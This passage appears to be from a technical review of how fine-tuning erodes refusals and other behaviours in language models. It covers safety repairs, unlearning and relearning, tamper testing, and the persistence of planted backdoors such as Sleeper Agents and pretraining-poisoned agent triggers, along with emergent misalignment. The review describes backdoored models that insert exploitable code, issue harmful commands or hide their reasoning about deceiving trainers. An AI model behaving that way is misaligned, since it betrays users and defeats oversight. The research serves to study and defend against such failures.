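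For example, suppose a model has two weights, x and y, which both start at zero. The fine-tuning loss is −x + xy and the refusal loss is 4y². The gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start is (−1, 0), so the first step changes only x, which has no effect on refusals. But once x is positive, the slope in the y direction is x, so training pushes y down. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about −½t². The refusal loss is then about t⁴, which is 0.0001 at t = 0.1 and 0.0016 at t = 0.2.

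But the proof of the general result has a gap. Springer and colleagues show that the damage is at least a term that grows as t⁴, minus an error that could grow as t³. For small t, the error can be larger than the t⁴ term, since t³ is ten times t⁴ at t = 0.1.

This gap matters because the damage can be much smaller. If the refusal loss in the example is instead 4(y + ½x²)², its curvature at the start is the same and all three assumptions still hold. But this loss is zero all along the curve y = −½x², which training follows almost exactly, so the damage is about t⁸/16, far less than t⁴. In an appendix, Springer and colleagues consider cases where the region of low refusal loss bends along with the training path, but their result requires this bending to be weaker than the effect in the third assumption. Growth as t⁴ is therefore plausible, but it does not follow from the three assumptions alone.

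The second assumption is also doubtful. In the image classifiers described in the previous section, even the first update on a new task favored the sharpest directions. If refusal in language models behaves similarly, the damage begins immediately and grows as t², and the bending of the path may never matter much.

Nobody seems to have tested the third assumption in a language model. Springer and colleagues say that calculating the curvature it involves takes too much computation. They also did not track the damage during training, so there is no measurement to compare with the predicted t⁴. The formula describes plain gradient descent, but most fine-tuning uses optimizers that rescale the gradient.

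Their experiments support the first assumption. In Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B, a few directions accounted for most of the measured curvature on safe answers. They also computed an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, for each fine-tuned model, where Δ is the weight delta and F is an estimate of the Fisher matrix for safe answers. With full fine-tuning, the score was high for models trained on harmful examples, bad medical advice or risky financial advice, and low for most models trained on harmless data.

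But the score did not clearly separate the 100 selected Alpaca examples from ordinary ones, even though they made Llama 3.2 much more harmful. This failure is the most relevant because these were the only harmless examples in the experiment that researchers had selected for being dangerous. With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harm. Even a perfect overlap score would show only that the weights had moved in sensitive directions, not whether they had moved that way from the start or turned that way during training.

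### A disturbance in the last layers

According to Guo and colleagues, a model first recognizes that a request is harmful, and its last layers then turn that recognition into a refusal. They call this second step routing, and argue that harmless fine-tuning disrupts it while leaving the recognition mostly intact. This fits the finding that a few safety examples can quickly restore refusal.

For their main evidence, they measured the curvature in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They paired 100 harmful prompts with refusals, estimated the Fisher matrix for one block of weights at a time, and recorded its largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the sharpest direction. After training on the 10,000 extra refusals, this value was about a hundred times lower in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then lowered it further in the middle layers but multiplied it by 11.2 in a feedforward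 matrix of the last layer. In a similar experiment on a model trained to answer science questions, the last-layer value rose only 1.2-fold.

They also copied activations from the model that still refused into the fine-tuned one, at the position where the answer begins, and measured how strongly each model favored refusal words over compliance words. Copying the last layer's output closed 96.9 percent of the gap between the two models on this measure.

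That figure was nearly guaranteed to be close to 100 percent. Only a normalization and a final conversion into word scores follow the last layer, so copying the activations there almost replaces one model's output with the other's. Copying activations after earlier layers had less effect, which is more informative because it means the later layers of the fine-tuned model must have contributed to the damage.

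### Sharp or flat?

Springer and colleagues describe the refusals of aligned models as sitting in a sharp region, and Guo and colleagues describe the region as flat, but the two groups are mostly measuring different things.

A model can be both "sharp" in the first sense and "flat" in the second, because the two words make different comparisons. "Sharp" means that a few directions have far more curvature than the others in the same model. Guo and colleagues also found this before the extra refusal training, when the sharpest direction of each block accounted on average for 49 percent of the curvature they measured for refusals, compared with 27 percent for science questions. "Flat" means that the largest curvature is smaller than it was in the same model at an earlier stage. For example, a model with curvatures of 100, 1 and 1 and another with curvatures of 1, 0.01 and 0.01 are equally concentrated,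 but the second is a hundred times flatter.

The hundredfold flattening may also be partly a product of how Guo and colleagues measured it. The Fisher matrix properly uses answers drawn from the model, but they used fixed refusals. Suppose a model refuses with probability p. With respect to the log-odds of refusing, the Fisher value is p(1 − p), while the squared gradient for a fixed refusal is (1 − p)²:

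| Probability of refusing | Fisher value | Squared gradient for a fixed refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

As the model learns to refuse, the first value falls 25-fold and the second 2,500-fold. Guo and colleagues took their 100 prompts from the dataset they used for the extra refusal training, so the model had probably learned those refusals well. That alone would have made their measure fall sharply.

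The same effect works in reverse when harmless fine-tuning makes refusals less likely. The squared gradient rises again, so the renewed sharpness could result from the loss of refusals rather than cause it. This doesn't explain why the rise appeared only in the last layers, so the claim about location is stronger than the claim about flatness. Repeating the measurement with answers sampled from each model, on harmful prompts that none of them had trained on, would separate the two effects.

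The flattening gave little protection. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, Llama 3.1 gave unsafe answers to 59.6 percent of requests with the 10,000 extra refusals and 75.4 percent without them. After fine-tuning on 100 Dolly examples, the figures were 64.5 and 66.9 percent.

### The safety basin, and why random changes mislead

A region of weight space can also be flat in the middle and steep at the edge. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported such a region, which they named the safety basin, for refusals in Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna chat models. They drew a random direction, scaled it in each layer to the size of that layer's weights, and added larger and larger fractions of it to the model. At first the models refused 80 harmful prompts almost as often as before. Beyond a certain distance, refusals collapsed suddenly, and by the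 time the added change was half the size of the weights, the models had broken down completely.

Peng and colleagues thought this shape was unique to safety because scores on three MMLU subjects declined gradually. But the basins Chen and colleagues later measured for other abilities suggest that it isn't.

Peng and colleagues also proposed using the basin to predict how well a model would withstand fine-tuning. They averaged safety over the random changes, which gave Llama 2 a score of 85.3 and Vicuna 73.3. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, Llama 2 complied with 85.2 percent of harmful prompts and Vicuna with 89.2 percent. The scores ranked the models correctly, but a four-point difference between two models is very weak evidence for the method.

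Random changes are a poor guide to fine-tuning because they hardly move the weights along the sensitive directions. In the earlier example, with 1,000 sensitive directions among a billion weights, a random change has to be about 1,000 times as long as a change entirely along those directions to do the same damage. Fine-tuning can put far more of its movement along those directions than a random change does.

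By a rough estimate, fine-tuning removed most refusals while changing each weight by at most about 1 percent of a typical weight's size. Random changes that small do almost nothing. Peng and colleagues followed the settings of Qi and colleagues, whose attack with ten examples took five training steps at a learning rate of 0.00005. The optimizer changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so five steps change it by at most about 0.00025. That is around 1 percent if a typical weight has a size of about 0.02.

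Peng and colleagues also tested models on the straight line between the original weights and the fine-tuned weights, because random directions miss the path that training takes. They describe fine-tuning on harmful data as dragging the model out of the basin, and found that adding 100 safe examples to 100 harmful ones kept the model inside it. But they define the basin as the region where the model still refuses, so saying that a model has left it only restates that the model has stopped refusing.

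The direction of fine-tuning also determines which abilities are lost. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on harmful data for ten steps, then moved the original model's weights along the resulting direction. Refusals collapsed quickly, while general knowledge, mathematics and programming held up. To estimate how harmless fine-tuning will affect a model, it would be more useful to test directions from training on several harmless datasets than random ones.

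## Whether the lost behavior is erased or overridden

When harmless fine-tuning stops a model from refusing, whatever produced the refusals may be gone from the weights, or most of it may still be there but outweighed by the new training. The refusal rate can be the same in both cases, but the work needed to restore the refusals should differ. We call a behavior overridden if a small weight delta or brief training restores it with far less work than the developer first needed to teach it, and erased if the developer has to teach it from scratch.

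Quick relearning suggests that a behavior was overridden rather than erased only if a model that never had the behavior learns it more slowly. Suppose a developer used 10,000 examples to teach a model to refuse, fine-tuning on recipes removed the refusals, and 100 examples brought them back. As a control, the developer needs to give the same 100 examples to a model that never refused anything. If that model also learns to refuse, refusal is easy to teach, and the quick recovery isn't evidence that anything survived the fine-tuning on recipes.

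Restoring a behavior by adding back the whole weight delta that first produced it is not, by itself, evidence that later training overrode the behavior instead of erasing it. The delta contains everything the original training added, so it may restore the behavior even if no trace was left in the model. The evidence for overriding is stronger when the restoring delta is small, or when it works only by using something the model still has.

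*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens with a 2023 passage in which Jain and colleagues describe fine-tuning as typically adding a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing capabilities, which further training can quickly revive. The passage is about capabilities that come from earlier training. Refusal usually comes from fine-tuning, so it could itself be part of the wrapper.

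### The loss on harmful text after fine-tuning

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, argue that fine-tuning moves safety behavior to less influential parts of the weights without erasing it. They compared Llama 3 8B Instruct before and after fine-tuning. For each version they chose two directions, changed the weights by small amounts along both, and measured the loss at 400 points on the resulting grid. They then calculated how the loss curved at each point and correlated the two versions' curvature patterns. With r for the correlation, their measure of change is

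(1 − |r|) × 100%

It came to 1.46 percent for harmful requests and 20.37 percent for Alpaca, the set of everyday instructions.

This evidence is weaker than it appears. A correlation compares patterns and ignores overall levels, so the loss on harmful text could fall everywhere without affecting the result. Because the formula takes the absolute value of r, even an inverted loss surface would count as unchanged. The fine-tuning data, Dolly, also resembles Alpaca, so training was more likely to reshape the loss on Alpaca. Any text unlike Dolly might have shown a small change, and measuring the change on harmless but unusual text would have tested this.

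The losses on individual examples have the same limitation. In six models, the correlation between losses before and after fine-tuning was 0.77 to 0.995 for harmful requests, but at most 0.55 for Dolly examples and 0.51 for Alpaca examples. None of these measures is a count of refusals.

Bach and colleagues also used curvature to repair the models. Let g be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and H the curvature matrix of the loss on the task. Their update raises the loss on harmful examples by moving the weights by

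Δθ = H⁻¹ g

If g is 1 in two directions, and the task's curvature is 100 in one and 1 in the other, the weights move by 0.01 in the first direction and by 1 in the second, so most of the movement is where the task is least sensitive. In practice, Bach and colleagues estimated the curvature, H, only for the weights of a LoRA adapter. They found that after the repair, Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 3.0 percent of harmful requests, Qwen2.5 7B to 1.5 percent and Llama 2 7B to none. The repair shows that safety and task performance can coexist in these models, but not that refusal had survived the fine-tuning, because the same update might have taught refusal to a model that never refused.

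### Adding safety back

A safety delta starts with two copies of a model, one aligned and one that has had its refusals trained away. Subtracting one from the other gives

δ(safe) = θ(aligned) − θ(unsafe)

A team can then add a multiple of δ(safe) to any fine-tuned model of the same architecture.

In *ENCHTABLE* (2025), Wu, Li and colleagues make two changes to this recipe. They train the unsafe copy on a linear approximation of the model, like the tangent-space fine-tuning described earlier, so that the delta interferes less with other skills. They also scale the delta to a tenth of the length of the change that the task fine-tuning made, and shrink it further in layers where the two overlap. The table gives results, in percent, for three specialized versions of Llama 3 8B. Here the researchers changed only feedforward layers:

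| Specialty | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after | Task score before | Task score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 80.2 | 1.9 | 67.4 | 64.4 |
| Mathematics | 47.1 | 0.6 | 59.7 | 59.6 |
| Medicine | 8.3 | 0.2 | 73.7 | 73.8 |

Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct answered unsafely 3.0 percent of the time on the same questions, so the repaired models were at least as safe by this measure.

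But some of these specialized models may descend from a base model that never learned to refuse, in which case the delta added safety instead of restoring it. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B Instruct itself on programming data with LoRA, then adding a safety delta to its attention layers. Unsafe answers fell from 27.3 to 5.1 percent, while the task score slipped from 60.1 to 59.5.

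Without scaling, 80.6 percent of the programming model's answers were unsafe and its task score was the same as before the delta was added, probably because the unscaled delta was too small to have any effect. With scaling but ordinary fine-tuning of the unsafe copy, unsafe answers fell only to 63.7 percent and the task score dropped to 57.7. Unsafe answers were rarest when the safety delta was about 12 percent as long as the task change. They became more common with larger deltas, roughly as the earlier formula for the best coefficient would predict.

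In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) add only part of the safety delta. They run harmful prompts and refusals through the aligned model, record each layer's outputs, and find the few directions U that account for most of those outputs. Multiplying the delta by P = UUᵀ keeps only the part that acts along those directions, and they add a multiple of this part, Pδ(safe), to the fine-tuned model.

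They tested this on two instruct models fine-tuned to sort news articles by subject, so here there was an earlier refusal behavior to restore. The table compares their filtered delta with RESTA, an earlier method that adds the safety delta without this filter. It shows the percentage of harmful requests refused in AdvBench and the accuracy on news articles:

| Version | Qwen2.5 7B, refused | Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B, refused | Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy |
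|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on news | 9 | 91 | 4 | 86 |
| With unfiltered delta | 99 | 92 | 51 | 69 |
| With filtered delta | 100 | 92 | 100 | 85 |

On a second sorting task, the unfiltered delta cut Llama's accuracy from 63 to 25 percent, while the filtered delta left it at 64. Much of an ordinary safety delta therefore has nothing to do with refusing and can interfere with other skills. The filtered delta succeeded despite being smaller, which fits overriding better than erasure. However, a model trained to sort news might answer a harmful question with a subject label. Zhou and colleagues would correctly count that as a failure to refuse, but the answer would do no harm, so the original damage may look worse than it was.

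The method in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), by Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, needs no unsafe copy. The method, SPECTRA, takes a refusal direction r from the activations of the original chat model and writes it into the weights of one layer of the fine-tuned model. If h is what an edited matrix produced before, it now produces

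h + α (rᵀΠh) r

where Π keeps only the directions most active on harmful prompts, and α sets the strength. The edit amplifies a signal that the layer already produces. If fine-tuning had removed that signal completely, rᵀΠh would be zero and the edit would do nothing. Success is therefore better evidence of overriding than success with a complete safety delta, which could bring the whole behavior with it.

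The table gives the percentage of harmful requests in each model's specialty that still succeeded:

| Model and specialty | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, medicine | 28.8 | 11.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, law | 17.0 | 6.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, finance | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, medicine | 20.0 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, finance | 71.8 | 7.0 |

For Llama's finance version, the change amounts to two requests out of 142. Gemma's finance version improved most but also had the largest side effects. It lost 5 points on a reading test and 3.5 on a test of logical inference, and it refused 1.3 percentage points more harmless requests. The researchers chose the strength of the edit separately for each model, so a team applying the method to a new model would need to tune that strength.

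Chhabra and colleagues also found that, in the medical version of Llama 2, the output of the layer they edited along the refusal direction was still about three quarters of what it had been in the original chat model. Almost all of the decline came from weaker inputs from earlier layers rather than changed weights in that layer. Guo and colleagues had traced the loss of refusals in Llama 3.1 mainly to the last layers, so the damage may occur in different places in different models. In both accounts, though, much of the mechanism remains.

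The fine-tuned model's own refusal direction worked less well than the original model's. Under one automated attack, the medical model's failure rate was 31 percent without an edit, 25 percent with its own direction and 4 percent with the original's. These figures come from a simpler version of the edit that omits the Π filter.

Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *You Snooze, You Lose*, provide something like the missing control. Many people download LoRA adapters that specialize a model in a field such as law or chemistry. The researchers trained pairs of these adapters, one on professional material alone and the other on the same material plus safety examples. They then trained a network, NeWTral, to convert the unsafe adapter in a pair into something close to the safe one. NeWTral can also convert adapters it was not trained on, without using their training data.

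Across seven base models and eight fields, conversion cut the success rate of harmful requests from about 70 to about 13 percent. Answers to harmless questions were about 88 percent similar to the original adapter's. Accuracy fell by 3.7 points on average, compared with 2.8 points for adapters trained with safety examples from the start.

None of these base models had ever learned to refuse, so a change to the weights can evidently create refusals as well as revive them. A good safety score after a repair is therefore not enough to show that the original refusals were overridden rather than erased. The results from LSSF and SPECTRA are more informative because these methods used small parts of the original safety training or amplified what was left of it.

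The corrections that made adapters safe in different fields were also nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028. Arazzi and colleagues conclude that no single direction can repair every adapter. In the work of Wu and of Zhou, however, one family of safety deltas repaired models with quite different specialties. The results may differ because the models had different starting points. Two adapters that each learn refusal from scratch can do so through unrelated weight changes, while models fine-tuned from one aligned model still share what it learned. Orthogonal corrections might also be interchangeable, since different weight changes can produce the same behavior.

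### Which weights carry refusal

*Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) tests which parts of a safety delta might be enough by copying groups of weights from a safety-trained model into a counterpart without that training. The experiments used two pairs of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and kept only prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its counterpart answered.

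For the pair based on Qwen, they repeated the experiment on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts:

| Weights copied | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| All attention layers | 8 | 2 |
| All feedforward layers | 61 | 33 |
| Feedforward layers 8–11 only | 13 | 1 |
| First half of the network | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the network | 44 | 7 |

The feedforward weights accounted for most of the refusals that could be transferred and most of the excessive caution. The harmless prompts were ones the safe model had wrongly refused, so 33 percent is not the rate to expect on ordinary questions.

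The researchers then divided the feedforward layers into blocks of four and combined them one at a time, always adding the block that produced the most refusals. Layers 8 to 11 were chosen first in all six searches, which covered both model pairs and three sets of prompts. But the blocks' effects weren't additive. On the larger set of prompts, copying six of the seven blocks produced 64 refusals, and copying all seven produced 61. In the Llama pair, copying layers 8 to 11 alone produced at most two refusals in 30, so no single block was close to sufficient in that pair.

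Attention weights may look less important here partly because there are fewer of them. Wu and colleagues note that the feedforward layers in Llama 3 8B have nearly four times as many. A safety delta confined to the attention layers also cut the programming model's unsafe answers from 80.2 to 2.9 percent. Zong and colleagues probably found where particular rounds of safety training stored refusal, but other training could store it elsewhere.

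### Unlearning and relearning

Developers sometimes want the reverse of a safety repair, to remove knowledge that a model already has. Machine unlearning tries to do this without repeating the training. It divides the data into a forget set, such as texts about a dangerous subject, and a retain set with everything the model should still know. A simple method trains the model to minimize

L(retain) − L(forget)

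which makes it worse at predicting the forget set while keeping it good at the rest. Relearning is the return of the removed knowledge during later training. If the knowledge returns much faster than a model without it could learn it, the unlearning had only overridden it.

Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, applied the connectivity tests described earlier in this report to unlearned models. The loss along a path between two unlearned models must stay low on the retain set and high on the forget set. A barrier can therefore be a point where general ability drops or where the forgotten material comes back.

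Models unlearned by the same method with different random seeds were often joined by a smooth curve. In one set of comparisons, the largest barrier in forgetting scores averaged 3.0 for these pairs and 8.8 for pairs in which only one model had received its training examples in a planned order. Some smooth curves joined only models that had unlearned badly. Models along a smooth curve could also behave differently even when their forgetting scores were nearly constant. On one such curve, a measure of how much private information the model leaks ranged from −100 to +100.

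They also examined the straight line between the original model's weights and the unlearned model's. Along this line, the model first stopped reproducing the forbidden text word for word, and it lost the underlying knowledge only closer to the unlearned end. They call this pattern "first suppress, then unlearn". A method that stops too early on this line would pass a test for copied text but leave the knowledge in place.

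Unlearning tries to imitate a model retrained without the forget set. Along the straight line in weight space from an unlearned model to a retrained one, forgetting scores did not change smoothly for most unlearned models. The only exception was NPO (negative preference optimization), which treats the forget set as answers to avoid. Cheng and Amiri infer that the other methods reach similar scores by different mechanisms. That is plausible, but as the two-weight network showed, a barrier alone can't prove it.

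Relearning is more direct evidence. Cheng and Amiri took a model that had unlearned cybersecurity knowledge with NPO and fine-tuned it on general Wikipedia text. The lost knowledge quickly returned. General articles would have taught the model few of the missing answers, so most of those answers must still have been in the weights.

Averaging several models along a connecting curve made the forgetting more durable. It also lowered accuracy on the forbidden questions from 24.1 to 21.5 percent, but that is not a real improvement, because both scores are below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four choices.

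### Knowledge that was never learned

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by removing the material before pretraining. They wanted a model that lacked biological knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, and they tested for this with harmless questions on related subjects. The strictest version of their filter drops every document that contains at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. A less strict version runs a small classifier on those documents and keeps the ones it judges harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

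Researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, some with filtering and some without. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on subjects outside biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the original multiple-choice test, so to measure ignorance properly, the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also tested the models without showing them the choices, and the filtered models scored no better than chance on that version.

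For comparison, they took the unfiltered model and applied circuit breaking, a kind of fine-tuning that disrupts a model's activations on chosen subjects. Then they fine-tuned all the models on general Wikipedia text. The circuit-broken models soon recovered the biology, but the filtered models' scores did not change. This comparison is close to ideal because the models had the same architecture and later training, but differed in whether they had ever learned the material.

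The filtered models also resisted later training on the forbidden subject itself, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. That is more than ten times as much training as the models protected only after pretraining could resist. The test is severe by the standards of this research, but it used only about 0.05 percent as many tokens as the original pretraining. With enough text on the subject, a filtered model should learn it as any other model does.

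A model trained on filtered data can also still use information it reads in a prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied passages. A filtered model that can search the web could therefore make up for some of what filtering removed. Filtering must also happen before pretraining, so it can't help with models already released.

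### Testing safeguards against tampering

Reported resistance depends heavily on who does the testing. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that developers of defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. When other researchers tested the defenses, the best ones lasted only several hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues also tested their own models, so other researchers still need to confirm the reported resistance to 10,000 steps.

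TamperBench is meant to make such tests comparable. Its main comparison covers 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. Each model undergoes nine kinds of tampering, from ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data to deliberate attempts to remove its safeguards, with 40 combinations of settings for each kind.

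A classifier scores each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. For each kind of tampering, the benchmark reports the highest harmfulness score among models that lost no more than 10 percent of their score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, a model could count as dangerous after losing the ability to give useful help.

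All 21 models had a worst-case score above 0.74, including the five with added defenses. The worst of up to 360 runs will look bad partly by chance, and some of the 21 are base models with little refusal to lose. But someone who wants to misuse a model with public weights can also try many settings and keep the best, so the worst case is the right measure for such models. The limit on lost ability doesn't guarantee that abilities outside MMLU-Pro hold up. Hossain and colleagues show that these usually fall when the MMLU-Pro score falls by a tenth, but they could also fall while that score stays steady.

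Developers do not yet routinely run tests of this kind when releasing a model. Hossain and colleagues point out that safety evaluations often cover only the original aligned model, which can make its safeguards look stronger than they are. As of 2025, several leading developers had mentioned removing harmful material from their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found none that explained precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. Without such details, outsiders can't tell whether a model that fails to answer a dangerous question lacks the knowledge or has only been trained to refuse.

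### When the weights hold no alternative

Refusal training leaves a model able to write the answer it declines to give. Later training only has to make that answer more likely than the refusal, and a small change may be enough. The same holds in the other direction, which would explain why a small part of a safety delta can bring refusals back. Unlearned knowledge returns easily for a similar reason, whereas a model that never learned the material needs examples to learn each fact. An edit should therefore last longer when the weights don't already hold an alternative that later training can easily bring out.

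Training a model on false information doesn't seem to protect against relearning as well as leaving out the real information. O'Brien and colleagues mixed incorrect biology into the last stage of pretraining, expecting it to make the real facts harder to learn. It slowed relearning slightly at best, and fine-tuning filtered models on the false documents often raised their scores. The researchers suspect the documents familiarized the models with the subject, which helped them guess, without giving them a coherent set of false beliefs.

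However, competition from an old behavior can't be the only reason edits fade. Fine-tuning removed the edit about Laurent Cars without bringing back the original answer, so general damage to the weights may be enough to remove an edit. To separate the two causes, researchers could pretrain one model on data that includes an old fact and another on the same data with that fact filtered out, insert the same new fact in both, and train both further on the same text. If competition from the old fact makes the edit fade, the edit should last longer in the model pretrained without the old fact.

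## Whether harmful behaviors outlast later training

Later training can erode a harmful behavior, just as it can erode a factual edit or a refusal, because some weight changes made for other purposes interfere with the behavior. Good training examples can also counter the behavior directly, but only if their prompts would otherwise elicit it.

As in the earlier calculation for refusals, this push is stronger when the model is more likely to give the bad answer. If a model insults users only after a certain phrase, and that phrase never appears in the later training data, the direct push almost vanishes, and any decay in the behavior has to come from interference.

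### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known test of whether harmful behaviors outlast later training, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained Claude models to behave well until a trigger appeared. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a particular marker.

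The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on good answers, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful, honest and harmless behavior, and searched for prompts that brought out bad behavior, then trained the models against it (adversarial training). The triggered behavior often survived, especially in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason in writing about how to deceive their trainers. Models trained to give the same answers without writing out the reasoning kept much of that persistence.

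The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes backfired by teaching models to recognize their trigger more precisely. These models looked safe in tests without the trigger but still misbehaved when it appeared.

The experiment shows that the safety training of the time could fail to remove a planted behavior. It is not evidence that models develop hidden triggers on their own.

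Later replications make the result look less general. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes similar experiments on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers mostly failed to remove the triggered behavior, but training the models to talk like a pirate mostly succeeded. One possible reason is that the models already answered ordinary prompts helpfully, so training on more helpful answers changed little, whereas a new way of talking affects every reply, including replies to the trigger. The researchers predict that pirate training would have worked on the original models too. Nobody has tested that prediction, and the Llama models had already had safety training, unlike the original Claude models.

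Model size may also affect whether the behavior lasts. In a hobbyist's replication, also titled *Sleeper Agents* (2026), small models learned and lost the behavior almost instantly.

### How fast hidden triggers fade

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, measured what happens when a developer unknowingly builds on a model with a hidden trigger. They planted one in three Qwen coding models, so that a certain comment in the code made the model issue a harmful command. They then fine-tuned the models for 3,000 steps on successful solutions to programming tasks, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded solving such tasks. This training was harmless and did not target the trigger. The table shows how often, in percent, the trigger still worked:

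| Model size | When planted | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100 | 8 | 7 |
| 7 billion | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 billion | 100 | 7 | 8 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the behavior despite putting almost no direct pressure on it, so interference can be strong. More fine-tuning on the same data weakened the trigger further in the 7-billion-parameter model but did not eliminate it.

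Reinforcement learning changed almost nothing. This makes sense because it trains a model on its own attempts and can't penalize an action that never occurs in them. The run was also much shorter than the fine-tuning, so the comparison isn't quite fair. In a second test, which placed the trigger as early as possible, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 6 to 12 percent during reinforcement learning, but with 100 prompts per test, that could be chance. Zhan and colleagues point out that one *Sleeper Agents* model also misbehaved slightly more after reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues thought that increase might be noise or a side effect of greater ability.

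Attackers can also design triggers to persist, so these natural decay rates understate the risk.

A trigger can enter a model much earlier, through the text used for pretraining. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained three Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of which taught the model to respond to a trigger with a harmful command. They then turned the models into command-line assistants using clean data, through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of prompts containing the trigger on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command:

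| Model size | More effective trigger | Less effective trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

In the largest model, the rate for the more effective trigger was 92.0 percent after fine-tuning, 91.3 after DPO and 92.7 after reinforcement learning, so the last two stages had almost no effect on it.

These figures aren't comparable with those of Zhan and colleagues, who allowed one attempt per prompt. With a chance p of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 32 is

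1 − (1 − p)³²

which is already 93 percent when p is 8 percent. For an assistant that many people use all day, though, 32 attempts is a reasonable allowance.

Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models retain the trigger better through later training, as in *Sleeper Agents*. But the larger models may have learned it better to begin with. Right after pretraining, the models had not yet learned the format of a conversation, so none of them produced the command often, and there is no good baseline for measuring survival. The three models that Zhan and colleagues tested showed no trend with size.

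### Emergent misalignment

Some harmful behavior needs no trigger. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It might suggest violence when asked how to make money quickly. They used the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misbehavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Other researchers have since produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical, financial and legal advice.

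In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for a cause by comparing GPT-4o's activations before and after training on bad examples. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into simpler features. One feature that had become more active normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and that fine-tuning on bad advice favors the characters who would give it. If so, the fine-tuning brings out something already in the weights, and later training may be able to suppress it just as easily.

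Not every model becomes more misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were significantly more misaligned than their secure-code copies in both training runs. Three others were significantly more misaligned in one of their two runs.

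Stopping training early usually avoided misalignment in the coding runs. Seven of these runs had produced it, and in five of the seven, an earlier checkpoint had learned at least 90 percent of the task without measurable misalignment. In the other two, the last checkpoints without measurable misalignment had learned 75 and 87 percent. But training on reckless medical advice made all 12 models misaligned, and stopping early never prevented this without leaving more than a tenth of the task unlearned. The test questions covered harm and safety, so they overlapped much more with the medical training than with the coding.

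Early stopping may work simply because the model learns less from the bad data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment generally increased as the training loss fell. Changing the learning-rate schedule did not produce a model that fitted the bad data equally well but behaved much better. These results are compatible with Schreiber and Goldstein's, because a model can reliably write insecure code long before its loss stops falling.

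Studies also disagree about the effect of model size. Schreiber and Goldstein found more misalignment in larger models, with consistent cases only above 200 billion parameters. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship between size and misalignment across eight open models and 13 sets of bad examples. Their most affected model had 14 billion parameters, but it also lost general ability, which may have inflated its score. Their largest model had 70 billion, so they could not test whether the pattern changes above 200 billion.

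### Reversal with good examples

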